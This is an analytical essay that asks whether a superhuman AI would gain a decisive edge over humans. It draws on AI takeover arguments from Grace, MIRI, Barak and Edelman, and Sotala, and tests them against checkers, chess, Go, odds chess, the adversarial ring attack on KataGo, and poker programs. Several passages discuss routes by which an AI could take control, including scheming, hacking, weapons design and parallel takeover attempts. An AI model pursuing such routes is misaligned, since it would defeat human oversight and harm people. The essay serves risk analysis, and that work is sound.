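# How much room there is above human ability in war, politics, business and science

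## The doubt about headroom and why it matters

In the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible. The classical arguments for an AI catastrophe assume that a system much more capable than people would win a conflict with them. That can hold only if the tasks that decide the conflict leave room above human ability. Some safety researchers and computer scientists doubt that they do. They suggest that war, politics and business depend so much on chance and unpredictable events that the best humans may already be close to the limit of what skill can achieve.

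*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning a risk of human extinction or something about as bad, and then looks for gaps in it. The argument is first that AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human will probably pursue goals, second that the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and third that they will be able to take control of the future from humans. Doubts about headroom affect only the third step. The systems could take control quickly, through new technology and clever scheming, or slowly, because smarter systems keep gaining money and power more easily than people do.

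The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, is very confident of this last step. MIRI's *The Problem* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks his audience to think of how badly chess programs beat people, then to picture the world as a larger chess board. MIRI thinks real life would be worse than chess for the weaker side because it offers far more kinds of move. It suggests that a superintelligent system would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans. MIRI calculates that such a nation would make two hundred years of scientific progress a week at that speed, but concedes that experiments would slow it down.

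That picture includes two claims, that the machine would choose better moves and that it would invent better weapons. MIRI expects a decisive win mainly because of technology, and compares it to a 21st-century army meeting an 11th-century one. The modern army would win even with a mediocre general. So if human strategists were already as good as strategists can get, MIRI's conclusion could still hold because of the machine's better science and engineering. The room for improvement in those fields therefore has to be tested separately.

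The ceiling of a task is the best performance that anyone or anything could achieve at it. Tic-tac-toe is a simple example of a task whose ceiling humans can reach. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, and an attentive child can learn to make none. Even the most powerful computer can do no better than draw against that child, so the game has no headroom above human ability.

Even where headroom exists, it may be too small to give a decisive edge, an advantage large enough to win reliably against determined opposition, even from a weaker starting position. Catastrophe by takeover requires such an edge. If a perfect player of some dice game beat the best human 55 times in 100, the game would have headroom, but that player would have only slightly better than even odds when staking everything on one round.

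### Where Grace expects room, and where she does not

Grace says the amount of headroom in the domains that matter is, as far as she knows, an open question. She sorts tasks by how much headroom they seem to have. She sees little in tasks where people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it, such as playing tic-tac-toe or reliably solving Rubik's cubes. She also sees little where people already get most of the possible value. A fork is perhaps 95 percent as good as a fork can be, so a machine that improved forks more than twice as fast as human designers still couldn't make one worth twice as much.

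Her remaining low-headroom group contains tasks where doing better quickly becomes intractable. Some computational problems are too hard for any computer once the problem exceeds a certain size. Chaotic systems magnify small errors until prediction fails, and Grace expects that AI probably could not forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. This group matters most for war and politics because its lack of room comes from complexity. The same difficulty that stops anyone from doing a task well can also leave a smarter player little to gain.

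Against these she sets four groups of task with plenty of apparent room:

- Competitive tasks, where the worth of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's, so that further improvement keeps its value as long as the opponent keeps improving too.
- Tasks that are worth twice as much when done twice as fast, and in which thinking time is what limits the speed.
- Tasks for which there is reason to think that the best possible play is radically better than any yet seen. Grace offers chess as a candidate and says she does not know the answer.
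- Tasks that humans do by very inefficient methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so the superiority of calculators at arithmetic was perhaps predictable. Grace suspects that much human thought borrows machinery built for something else, and says that she seems to reason about macroeconomics with her intuitions about water.

She qualifies the entry on competition. Many contests are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss, and if all sides invest in getting better, nobody ends up ahead of where they began. AI could probably beat humans at such a contest but could not extract more from it than humans ever did, so its headroom is high or low depending on which of these is being asked about. The catastrophe argument is concerned with whether AI could beat humans, so her qualification does little to reduce the worry.

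A larger difficulty with that entry is that tic-tac-toe is itself a zero-sum contest. Competition makes each improvement worth having, but it doesn't ensure that further improvement is possible or that its effects can be distinguished from luck. War, electoral politics and much of business are both competitive and chaotic, so they fall on both of Grace's lists, and sorting by category cannot settle how much headroom they have. Her own guess about headroom in general is "a lot, but it isn't obvious".

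Grace also sketches how the world would look if the doubt were right. Advertisements become much better, but resistance to them soon does too. Superb virtual prosecutors face superb virtual defence lawyers, so trials come out as before. Plans can become only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty makes them unworkable. Science has a short golden age and then slows again, except in areas where thinking was the main bottleneck. The courtroom and advertising examples depend on both sides having equally good machines, so we can learn little from them about a contest in which one side's machines are better.

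Two researchers in alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) replied to Grace in 2022 that the risk argument does not require headroom in all tasks, or even in most. They wrote that two conditions are enough. The first is that some economically valuable tasks have a lot of headroom, which gives companies a reason to build very powerful systems. The second is that taking over the world does too, in the sense that AI will be better at taking over than people are at defending. Their logical point is right, so even a long list of tasks like fork design cannot refute the argument.

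But their claim about takeover is the very thing in dispute, and they assert it without argument. They call it very clear and guess that most of their readers agree. They also stress that companies will go on building ever more capable systems, so the limits of a slightly superhuman one hardly matter. That works if extra capability keeps adding power over events. If the ceiling on strategy is low, a system far above the human level gains no more from its cleverness in that field than one slightly above it. Taking over the world would also involve some mixture of forecasting, persuasion, fighting, commerce and invention. Nobody has measured it as a single task, so evidence about its headroom has to come from those fields.

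### Long plans and quick reactions

The best-developed argument that the ceiling on strategy is low comes from *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, written in 2022 by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They expected AI to surpass people within a few decades in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery. In their view, one can judge a finished piece of work in these fields on its own merits, for example by checking that a program passes its tests or that a bridge design carries the load. They call the goals of such work short-term. A strategy for a company or a country has a long-term goal, and nobody can assess the strategy with confidence before carrying it out.

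They argue that extra information-processing ability helps less as the horizon (how far ahead a prediction or plan reaches) gets longer, because real events involve many people and organisations that are themselves hard to predict. Past some horizon, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, and an elaborate plan that branches into moves and countermoves loses most of its value. They cite the test scores of chief executives as support, since these are above average but not exceptional.

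Barak and Edelman also argue that humanity would have short-term AI to help it against a hostile AI with long-term goals, for example by writing secure software or detecting attacks. They imagine two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm's advantage to be muted, if it has one at all. For people to lose control, they argue, AI with long-term goals would have to dominate even an opponent equipped like the first firm.

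Even if long-range strategy has a low ceiling, that protects very little if the short-term systems on the human side are unreliable or worse than the attacker's. A hostile system could then win through hacking or weapons design, where Barak and Edelman themselves expect machines to excel. A reader of their essay also objected that they would have to rule out every deep strategy, since an AI needs to find only one that works. MIRI likewise says that a superintelligent system could prepare many takeover attempts at once and succeed with any of them. That argument is fair as far as it goes, but it overlooks that a failed attempt would usually put the defenders on guard. Barak and Edelman say only that their claims are more likely true than false.

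The argument from unpredictability is older than their essay. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a version of it in 2016, writing that uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks, until more computing power no longer helps. Sotala's 2017 study, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepted that such limits on prediction exist but argued, against Lawrence, that they do not imply humans are anywhere near them.

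Kaj Sotala had several reasons for thinking that humans are not near the point where more intelligence stops being useful. The width of the birth canal, the energy that neurons use, the speed of their signals and the growing share of a larger brain that goes to wiring all constrain the human brain. These constraints have nothing to do with how useful intelligence is, so it would be a strange coincidence if the gains from it ran out at just the level they allow. The gains also continue to the top of the human range. Sotala cites a fifty-year American study of exceptionally able young people. About 1 percent of the general population held a patent, compared with 3.8 percent of those in the bottom quarter of the ablest 1 percent, 7.5 percent of those in the top quarter, and 19 percent of a group selected for ability at the one-in-ten-thousand level.

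The evidence about patents is real but narrow. Barak and Edelman would expect ability to help with inventing, so the figures don't test their claim about leaders. The argument from coincidence is also limited, because it gives a reason to expect room above human intelligence in general but doesn't measure the room in any particular task. The width of the birth canal may have limited human intelligence, for example, but a child can still learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

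The review of research on human expertise in Sotala's 2016 preprint bears more directly on strategy. Skilled firefighters and chess players recognise the type of situation, know what to expect next, and run a short mental simulation if something looks odd. They seldom work through every option. People can develop this kind of skill only where the situation offers dependable cues. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom the preprint quotes, say that long-term political forecasting offers practically none. Warfare and poker are different, they say, because the best moves reliably improve the chance of success even though both are highly uncertain.

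Sotala concludes from this that no AI could draw up a master plan for conquering the world, since nobody can foresee every contingency, but that it could still adapt to new situations faster than its human adversaries. Expert players don't work out a whole game before the first move either. If Sotala is right, much of what Barak and Edelman show about long plans is irrelevant. A side that predicts the next week slightly better than its opponent, and makes a new plan every week, can do without a forecast for next year if its weekly gains add up faster than bad luck and the opponent's replies wipe them out. That may happen in some fields and not in others.

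Sotala became more cautious between drafts. He wrote in the preprint that the limits of prediction hardly constitute a "meaningful upper bound" on what AI could do. In the version revised after peer review, he wrote that there is a "reasonable chance" that AI could substantially outperform humans in many domains. In both versions he set aside the question of what other AI would exist by then to detect and resist such a system. Barak and Edelman begin with that question.

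### Skill against money, allies and standing

Separately from the doubt about headroom, Grace points out that a much more skilful side can still lose if the other side has more of everything else. Money, social standing, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness all help in gaining power, and AI systems may not have much of any of these. The catastrophe argument depends on the assumption that a difference in intelligence will eventually outweigh any difference in starting resources, and she knows of no reason to think it will.

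Her evidence is cases in which the cleverer party did not take over. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn, very roughly, $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than the people they represent, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force. The human comparisons would reveal little if people differed too little in ability, but Grace argues that the spread from mediocre to excellent is often large. She uses chess as an example, though her figures for the lower end of that scale are guesses from a question-and-answer site.

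The obvious counterexample is humanity's dominance over other animals, which Grace attributes mostly to shared knowledge. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. We should therefore not expect a single system somewhat smarter than any person to outdo a whole society. But Grace also guesses that AI would probably be better than people at both absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and coordinating.

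I would not lean hard on the earnings figures.

A salary measures what someone's work sells for, not who would win a fight. Grace's cases do show that talent does not make up for a poor starting position, at least within the range of human ability and under laws that stop clever people from seizing things. They don't show what a much wider gap in ability would do.

### Four questions for any contest

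Whether a smarter side would hold a decisive edge in a given field comes down to four questions.

1. How far are the best humans from the ceiling? If they are already there, as in tic-tac-toe, the other questions lapse. In a few games mathematics or computation gives the answer. In most of life the ceiling is unknown, and the best available evidence is whether anyone, human or machine, has recently pulled clear of the previous best.

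2. How much does chance decide? The part of a result that comes from chance and not from skill is noise. A field can have a distant ceiling and so much noise that the better side often loses anyway.

3. How often does the contest repeat? The player who wins 55 percent of single rounds will win the majority of 101 independent rounds about 84 percent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 rounds about 99.9 percent of the time. Repetition turns a slight advantage into a reliable one, provided that no early defeat is fatal. A trader may place thousands of bets a year, whereas a country may fight one war in a generation and not survive losing it.

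4. How far does skill make up for fewer resources? An AI bent on taking over might well begin with less money, fewer allies and no army. Board games allow a direct test, because the stronger player can give up a piece before the first move and see whether skill still wins.

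## Measuring headroom and luck in checkers, chess, Go and backgammon

The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating for chess players that turns playing strength into a number. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, a lead of 400 about 0.91, and a lead of 800 about 0.99. At 0.99 the weaker player can hope for something like one draw in fifty games. A player who scores 55 percent, by contrast, is only 35 points ahead.

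### How close the best humans are to perfect play

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 500 billion billion possible positions, too many to examine one by one. The team worked backwards from the end of the game and stored the correct result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, 39 trillion positions. They then searched forwards from the opening until every line of play that mattered reached a position with a known result. This gave them a strategy that never loses. Nobody knows how well a perfect player would do at chess or Go.

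At least one human came close to that standard. Marion Tinsley lost three games between 1950 and 1991. The record may overstate his skill a little, since a perfect opponent might have punished mistakes that his human rivals missed. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* also reports that those rivals played dull games in the hope of a draw. In 1992 he still narrowly beat Chinook, the program Schaeffer's team had built to challenge him. He fell ill during the 1994 rematch and withdrew, and by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player. So there was some headroom above Tinsley, but a perfect program would probably have drawn most of its games with him.

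The gap is much wider in chess. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to about 2,800 for a world champion, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. The best chess programs, or engines, have ratings of roughly 3,600 on computer rating lists. Taken at face value, that is a lead of about 800 points over the world champion.

The two scales are not strictly comparable, though. A rating only measures a player against others in the same pool, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would change no prediction about games between engines. Humans earn their ratings in human tournaments, while engines earn theirs against other engines, on fixed hardware and at fixed time limits. Humans and engines now rarely play serious games on even terms, so there is little evidence of how the two scales line up. The engines' advantage is certainly large, but 800 points is only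 a rough estimate of it.

It is harder to say how far the engines themselves are from perfect play. The top engines are close in strength. Schröder's *Further testing Leela-0.32* reports that the engine Leela scored 52.6 percent against Stockfish 17.1, a lead of 18 rating points. Draws also limit how high any rating can go. A perfect player that beat the best engine in one game out of ten and drew the other nine would score 55 percent, which would put its rating only 35 points higher.

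Go players measure a gap in skill more directly, by letting the weaker player put extra stones on the board before the stronger one moves. Two such stones are worth about 18 points of territory. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, says that the engine FineArt gives professionals two stones in casual online games at a minute a move and wins about 90 percent of them.

In July 2026 the world's strongest player, Shin Jinseo, played three games against the engine KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He lost the first badly, then won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) says that Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. The extra time was part of the handicap, which Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes as an attempt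 to give both sides roughly equal chances. Morse also believes that the organisers had turned down the settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. Three games are a small sample, but a player with a 10 percent chance in each would win at least two of them only about 3 percent of the time. Two stones and a lot of extra time therefore look close to a fair handicap for the best human player.

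Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, and perhaps within half a stone, because the best engines can barely beat one another. If he is right, perfect play is at most about three stones above the best human, which matches an old saying among Go players about the handicap a master would need against God.

### Chollet's bound

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, argued in March 2026 that intelligence cannot grow without limit. In posts that the blog Noahpinion quotes, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, further improvements are small. He accepts that smart humans are not quite at the bound. Machines, he adds, will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect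 recall, but he thinks people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

Games can test this only indirectly, because Chollet is talking about how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and a Go engine gets its strength from far more practice games than any person could play. Still, games show how much it matters to be slightly closer to the ceiling.

In some ways the games support him. Tinsley played checkers nearly as well as it can be played. In Go, three stones are worth around 30 points on a board of 361 intersections, so the best human already gets most of the possible value from their moves, and engines would have little left to gain if Morse's estimate is right.

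But a small gap in quality can decide nearly every game. A ball that is 95 percent round may be good enough for most purposes, but it loses a contest to one that is 98 percent round if nothing else affects the result. Morse says that even Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to the engine AlphaGo in 2017, never had a chance of winning a game without a handicap. In such losses, according to Morse, the human seldom blunders. He makes a long series of moves that each lose perhaps a fifth of a point, too little for him to notice, and the engine keeps the lead this gives it.

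Chollet's point about tools is weaker in board games than elsewhere. Professionals have had ten years to study with engines, and Shin opened his second game against KataGo with a long, complicated sequence he had memorised using KataGo's own analysis. He still needed a two-stone handicap. With an engine beside him he could have played as well as KataGo, but only by letting the engine choose the moves.

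Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, takes Chollet's idea seriously but doubts that groups of people with tools can match everything a machine does. He argues that people have to put what they know into words before others can use it, whereas a computer can work with patterns too diffuse for anyone to explain. Go offers some support for this. Morse thinks that Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging who was ahead in a position. Nobody has managed to turn that judgement into rules a human could follow.

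### Skill, luck and repetition

In chess and Go the players can see the whole board and roll no dice. To see what happens when chance plays a larger part, suppose that a player's performance in one contest is

performance = skill + luck

and that the better performance wins. Let Δ be the gap in skill between two players. Let luck be a random amount, different for each player and each contest, that follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a spread of σ. The difference between the two players' luck then has a spread of σ√2, because independent sources of randomness partly cancel. The better player wins a single contest with probability

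Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a given value.

If the skill gap equals the spread of luck, the better player wins 76 percent of the time, equivalent to a lead of 200 Elo points. If luck is four times as large and both players' skill stays the same, the better player wins only 57 percent of the time, a lead of about 50 points. A small Elo lead can therefore reflect either a small difference in skill or a large difference hidden by luck.

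Repetition undoes the damage. Over n contests the luck averages out, and the probability that the better player has the higher average performance is

Φ(√n · Δ / (σ√2))

With four times the noise, the better player needs 16 contests to get back to a 76 percent chance of coming out ahead. The number of contests needed grows with the square of the noise, so twice the noise requires four times as many. To be 99 percent sure of coming out ahead, the better player in this example needs 11 contests at the original level of noise and 174 at the higher one. Both numbers are somewhat higher if only wins and losses are counted, not margins.

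The calculation assumes that luck is independent from one contest to the next and that nobody drops out after a loss.

Backgammon is a good real example. Dice determine which moves a player may make, and skill lies in choosing among them, so a beginner with good rolls can beat a champion in a short match. The First Internet Backgammon Server, which opened in 1992, allows for this with its own version of Elo's formula. In a match to n points, it gives the favourite a winning chance of

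1 / (1 + 10^(−D√n/2000))

A player with a 200-point lead has a 56 percent chance of winning a match to one point, 67 percent in a match to nine points and 76 percent in a match to twenty-five. In chess, the same lead gives a 76 percent chance in a single game. The square root is built into the formula, so these backgammon figures are predictions, not measured results, but they follow the same pattern as the model above.

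A small advantage in skill can also add up over a single game. Shin's last game against KataGo lasted more than two hundred moves, and each gave the better player another chance to gain a fraction of a point. Backgammon also involves many decisions, but every turn adds luck through a new roll of the dice.

In 2020 the economists Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler tried to put different games on one scale of skill and chance. Their method starts with the Elo system, in which a player's rating changes after each game by k times the difference between the actual and the expected score. Lambrecht (2020) explains in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker* that they choose k separately for each type of game so that the ratings predict results as accurately as possible. They then measure how widely the players' ratings spread. A wide spread means that the winner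 can usually be predicted.

Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) used more than four million online games to measure the spread of players' ratings in chess, poker and the German card game skat. The standard deviation was over 170 points in chess and no more than 30 in either card game. When the economists replaced every other chess result with a coin toss, the standard deviation fell to 45, still above the figure for either card game, so they counted poker and skat as more than half luck. They ranked Go above chess for skill, and the simple card game Mau-Mau well below poker.

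| Game | Spread of ratings (standard deviation) | Chance that a player one standard deviation better wins |
|---|---|---|
| Go | wider than chess | higher than in chess |
| Chess | over 170 | about 73% or more |
| Chess with half the results decided by coin toss | 45 | about 56% |
| Poker and skat | up to 30 | up to about 54% |
| Mau-Mau | well below poker | close to 50% |

The percentages in the table come from applying Elo's formula to the spreads. Even in poker, a player one standard deviation better than the opponent has about a 75 percent chance of having won more games after about a hundred.

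The ranking depends on how much a game's players differ from one another, so it doesn't measure headroom. The players could all be far below the ceiling or all be at it. Competent adults always draw at tic-tac-toe, so their ratings would have no spread, like those of people tossing coins. *Ludometrics* (2018) avoids this confusion by treating skill and luck as separate quantities. It puts tic-tac-toe low on both, slot machines low on skill and high on luck, chess high on skill and low on luck, and poker high on both.

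Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, used a statistical model to try to separate luck, which produces upset wins, from depth, which is greater when a contest has many distinct levels of ability. In most sports and games they found shallow competition and little sign of upsets beyond what the shallowness explained. Human and animal social hierarchies tended to be deep, but even big underdogs sometimes won a challenge. This is a reason not to treat board games as typical, since a contest can have many levels of skill and still give the weaker side a real chance each time.

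### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Handicap chess, or odds chess, tests whether the stronger side's skill can make up for a missing piece. For a long time engines did poorly at it against grandmasters. At one time limit, the best result at knight odds was the engine Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches, according to *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024). Volunteers then trained versions of Leela, a free neural-network engine, to play a piece down. In 2024 one version gave the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman a knight and won fourteen games, drew two and lost two.

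Later games used larger handicaps. The results below come from Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Hikaru Nakamura and Jeffery Xiong are both grandmasters and among the world's strongest players of fast chess.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each human player | Score (Leela first) |
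|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Nakamura | blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| a rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| a rook | club players to international masters, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| a queen, while the human gives up a knight | Xiong | mostly 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |
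| a queen | Nakamura | bullet (even faster than blitz) | drawn match |

Xiong was the only player to win the prize for a positive score at queen-for-knight odds. Titled players had played more than 400 games at 3 minutes plus one second a move, and only one of them besides Xiong came near an even score.

A side that starts a rook down loses against a perfect opponent, so Leela can win from such positions only because people make mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means losing more pawns. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, adds that the side with less material should avoid equal trades, since having eight units against nine is better than having four against five. Leela therefore keeps the position complicated and waits for mistakes. In the long games in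 Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97 percent, as measured by the chess site Lichess, while some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The winners mostly succeeded by simplifying into an endgame.

Kaufman compared the Jerusalem games with the blitz games and estimated that the extra time was worth about 600 Elo points to the humans. He thinks that with 90 minutes on the clock, a knight is a fair handicap against a grandmaster rated about 2,600, and a rook against an international master rated about 2,400. If that is right, Elo's formula gives a 2,800 player an expected score of about 0.76 against Leela without a knight and 0.91 without a rook. These figures are rough, because few of the long games were against strong players and Leela's results improved as its opponents got better. Leela was also playing at blitz speed, with up to a dozen games at once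 on a single graphics card.

The same advantage in skill is worth much less when the weaker side has time to think. It can make up for a missing rook against almost any human in fast games, but probably not even for a missing knight against the very best players in slow ones.

It is also worth less when the weaker side is happy with a draw. A man rated 2,082 on Lichess reported in the discussion under Kaufman's post that he had lost nine of fourteen games at rook odds and drawn the other five. In the games he posted, he locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth until the position repeated. Shin did something similar in Go when he filled much of the board early, so that KataGo had less room to catch up. Morse says Shin deliberately gave away some of his lead in the last game to keep things simple.

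### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A weaker player can also win by knowing in advance where the stronger one goes wrong. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The attack can succeed even when KataGo's search makes ten million visits to possible positions before each move.

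A Go expert on the team learned the trick and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs convincingly, though they are far stronger than he is at ordinary Go.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that further training of the attacker produced a version that won 65 percent of its games against the improved KataGo of December 2023. The developers then added positions from that version to KataGo's training, but another version won 56 percent of its games against the KataGo of May 2024, even when KataGo searched fairly deeply. The added training made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness. A human would easily have handled all the positions that fooled KataGo.

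Morse says that the trick no longer works on the current KataGo and played no part in Shin's wins. A person who tries the old ring pattern today may well fail, but the developers had also patched the earlier versions, and only a newly trained attacker showed that the patch was incomplete. Morse also believes that KataGo makes mistakes in many other kinds of position, which people could understand, though less easily than the ring.

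This weakens his estimate that KataGo is within a stone of perfect play. He based it on how hard the top engines find it to beat one another, but several of them shared a blind spot that ordinary play between them hadn't exposed. His figure is best read, as he says, as the gap between KataGo and a perfect player who doesn't know its particular weaknesses. An opponent who knows them can have a decisive advantage.

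However, Wang and colleagues' attack relied on unlimited games against a fixed copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. Shin could also study KataGo at home, since anyone can download it. A defender looking for such a weakness in a hostile AI system would need similar access, and the system might change before anyone could use what they found.

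## Poker and Stratego, two games of bluff

Poker and Stratego are hidden-information games, in which players cannot see everything that matters, as they can in chess or Go. Each poker player holds cards that nobody else can see. In Stratego, a board game of war, each side's pieces look alike from the front, so a player learns what an enemy piece is only by fighting it. These games resemble war, politics and business more closely than chess does, because people there also act on guesses about what their rivals have and mean to do. Poker fascinated John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, and *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) quotes his remark that real life "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception".

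Many people expected games of bluff to favour human judgement. According to GeekWire, bluffing seemed peculiarly human, and such games looked hard for machine learning. The owner of Gravon, a website for Stratego players, says in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that many players thought no program would ever be real competition for them.

There was also a technical reason for doubt. A chess program can look for the move that leads to the best position, but in poker the value of a bet depends on which other hands the player would have bet in the same way, because the opponent draws conclusions from the bet. A program therefore cannot work out how to play one situation without considering how it would have played many others.

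### Bluffing by arithmetic

A player can bluff well without reading anyone's face. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, and Ann is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. Ben holds a middling hand and doesn't know which Ann has. Ann can bet 100 chips or not bet. If she bets, Ben can call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot).

If Ann bets only her strong hands, Ben can fold every time she bets, and she averages 50 chips. If she bets every hand, Ben can call every time, and she again averages 50. If she instead bets all her strong hands and half of her worthless ones, one bet in three is a bluff. When Ben calls, he wins 200 chips a third of the time and loses 100 two thirds of the time, so he breaks even. Ann averages 75 chips whether he calls or folds.

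Ann's mixture and Ben's strategy of calling half of her bets form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, nobody can beat an equilibrium strategy on average if the players take turns in the better seat.

In the same example, equilibrium play earns less than Ann could win from a predictable opponent. If Ben always calls, she would do best never to bluff, and if he always folds, she should bluff every time. Either way she would average 100 chips, compared with 75 for the equilibrium strategy. But exploiting Ben's habits gives up the safety of equilibrium play. Once he notices that Ann has stopped bluffing, he can start folding and bring her average down to 50.

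Real poker has far too many situations to solve by hand, so programs approach an equilibrium by playing against themselves. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe the usual method. The program begins by choosing at random. For every action a available at a decision, it keeps a running total R(a), called regret. After each practice hand it updates the total:

R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − Σ p(b)·v(b)

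Here v(a) is what action a would have earned, p(b) is the probability with which the program currently chooses action b, and the sum is what its current mixture earned on average. Next time, the program gives more probability to actions with higher regret. If one copy of the program folds too often, the other copy's regret for not bluffing grows, and it bluffs more. Calling then becomes more profitable, so the first copy calls more. The mixture may swing back and forth, but its average over all practice hands moves towards an equilibrium. The method needs no record of human games.

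### The matches against professionals

Researchers first came close to a complete solution in limit hold'em for two players, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and just under 100 trillion decision points. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) announced a program, Cepheus, that had essentially solved the game. According to Wikipedia's *Cepheus (poker bot)*, even a perfect opponent could win only 0.000986 big blinds per hand from Cepheus on average, or about one big blind, a forced bet that sets the scale of the game, every thousand hands. Limit hold'em is therefore one of the few hidden-information games in which the best possible level of play is known, and a machine has practically reached it.

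In no-limit hold'em, players may bet any amount up to all their chips, which raises the number of decision points above 10^160. The results below, from the main matches against professionals, are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin, and a player who folded every hand of a two-player game would lose 750.

| Program | Announced | Players at the table | Human opponents | Hands | Program's result |
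|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | 2015 | 2 | 4 professionals | 80,000 | −91 |
| DeepStack | 2017 | 2 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +492 |
| Libratus | 2017 | 2 | 4 specialists | 120,000 | +147 |
| Pluribus | 2019 | 6 | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | +48 |

Claudico prepared most of its strategy in advance by solving a much smaller version of the game that treated similar hands and bets as identical. DeepStack computed a new strategy at every decision by looking a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate what each possible hand would be worth from there. DeepStack's result looks the most impressive, but Brown and Sandholm point out that its opponents were not specialists in two-player no-limit poker. Only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands that Moravčík and colleagues had asked them to play.

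Libratus is better evidence about the best humans. Its four opponents specialised in this form of the game, played for twenty days in January 2017 and shared $200,000 according to their results. Libratus beat each of them, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives its final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. The specialists lost about a fifth as fast as someone who folded every hand, so there was plenty of room above their level of play.

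Brown and Sandholm mostly kept Libratus from exploiting its opponents' mistakes, because doing so would have made it exploitable too. But it did learn from how they bet. Each night it looked for bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that it had not prepared for, and computed equilibrium replies to them. The professionals' search for weak spots therefore helped to repair the program. The attackers who beat KataGo at Go had an easier target, because they faced a fixed copy of the program.

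Pluribus extended the result to six players, although an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee against losing in games with more than two players. Besides the match in the table, Carnegie Mellon University reports that the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* gives the program's win rate as 48, which is lower than those of the two-player programs but still close to what professionals call sizeable.

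### How many hands it takes

Let μ be a player's average win per hand and σ the spread (standard deviation) of the result of a single hand. If the hands are independent, the player is ahead after n hands with probability

P(ahead after n hands) = Φ(μ√n / σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, as in the earlier model of skill and luck. For Libratus, μ was 0.147 big blinds.

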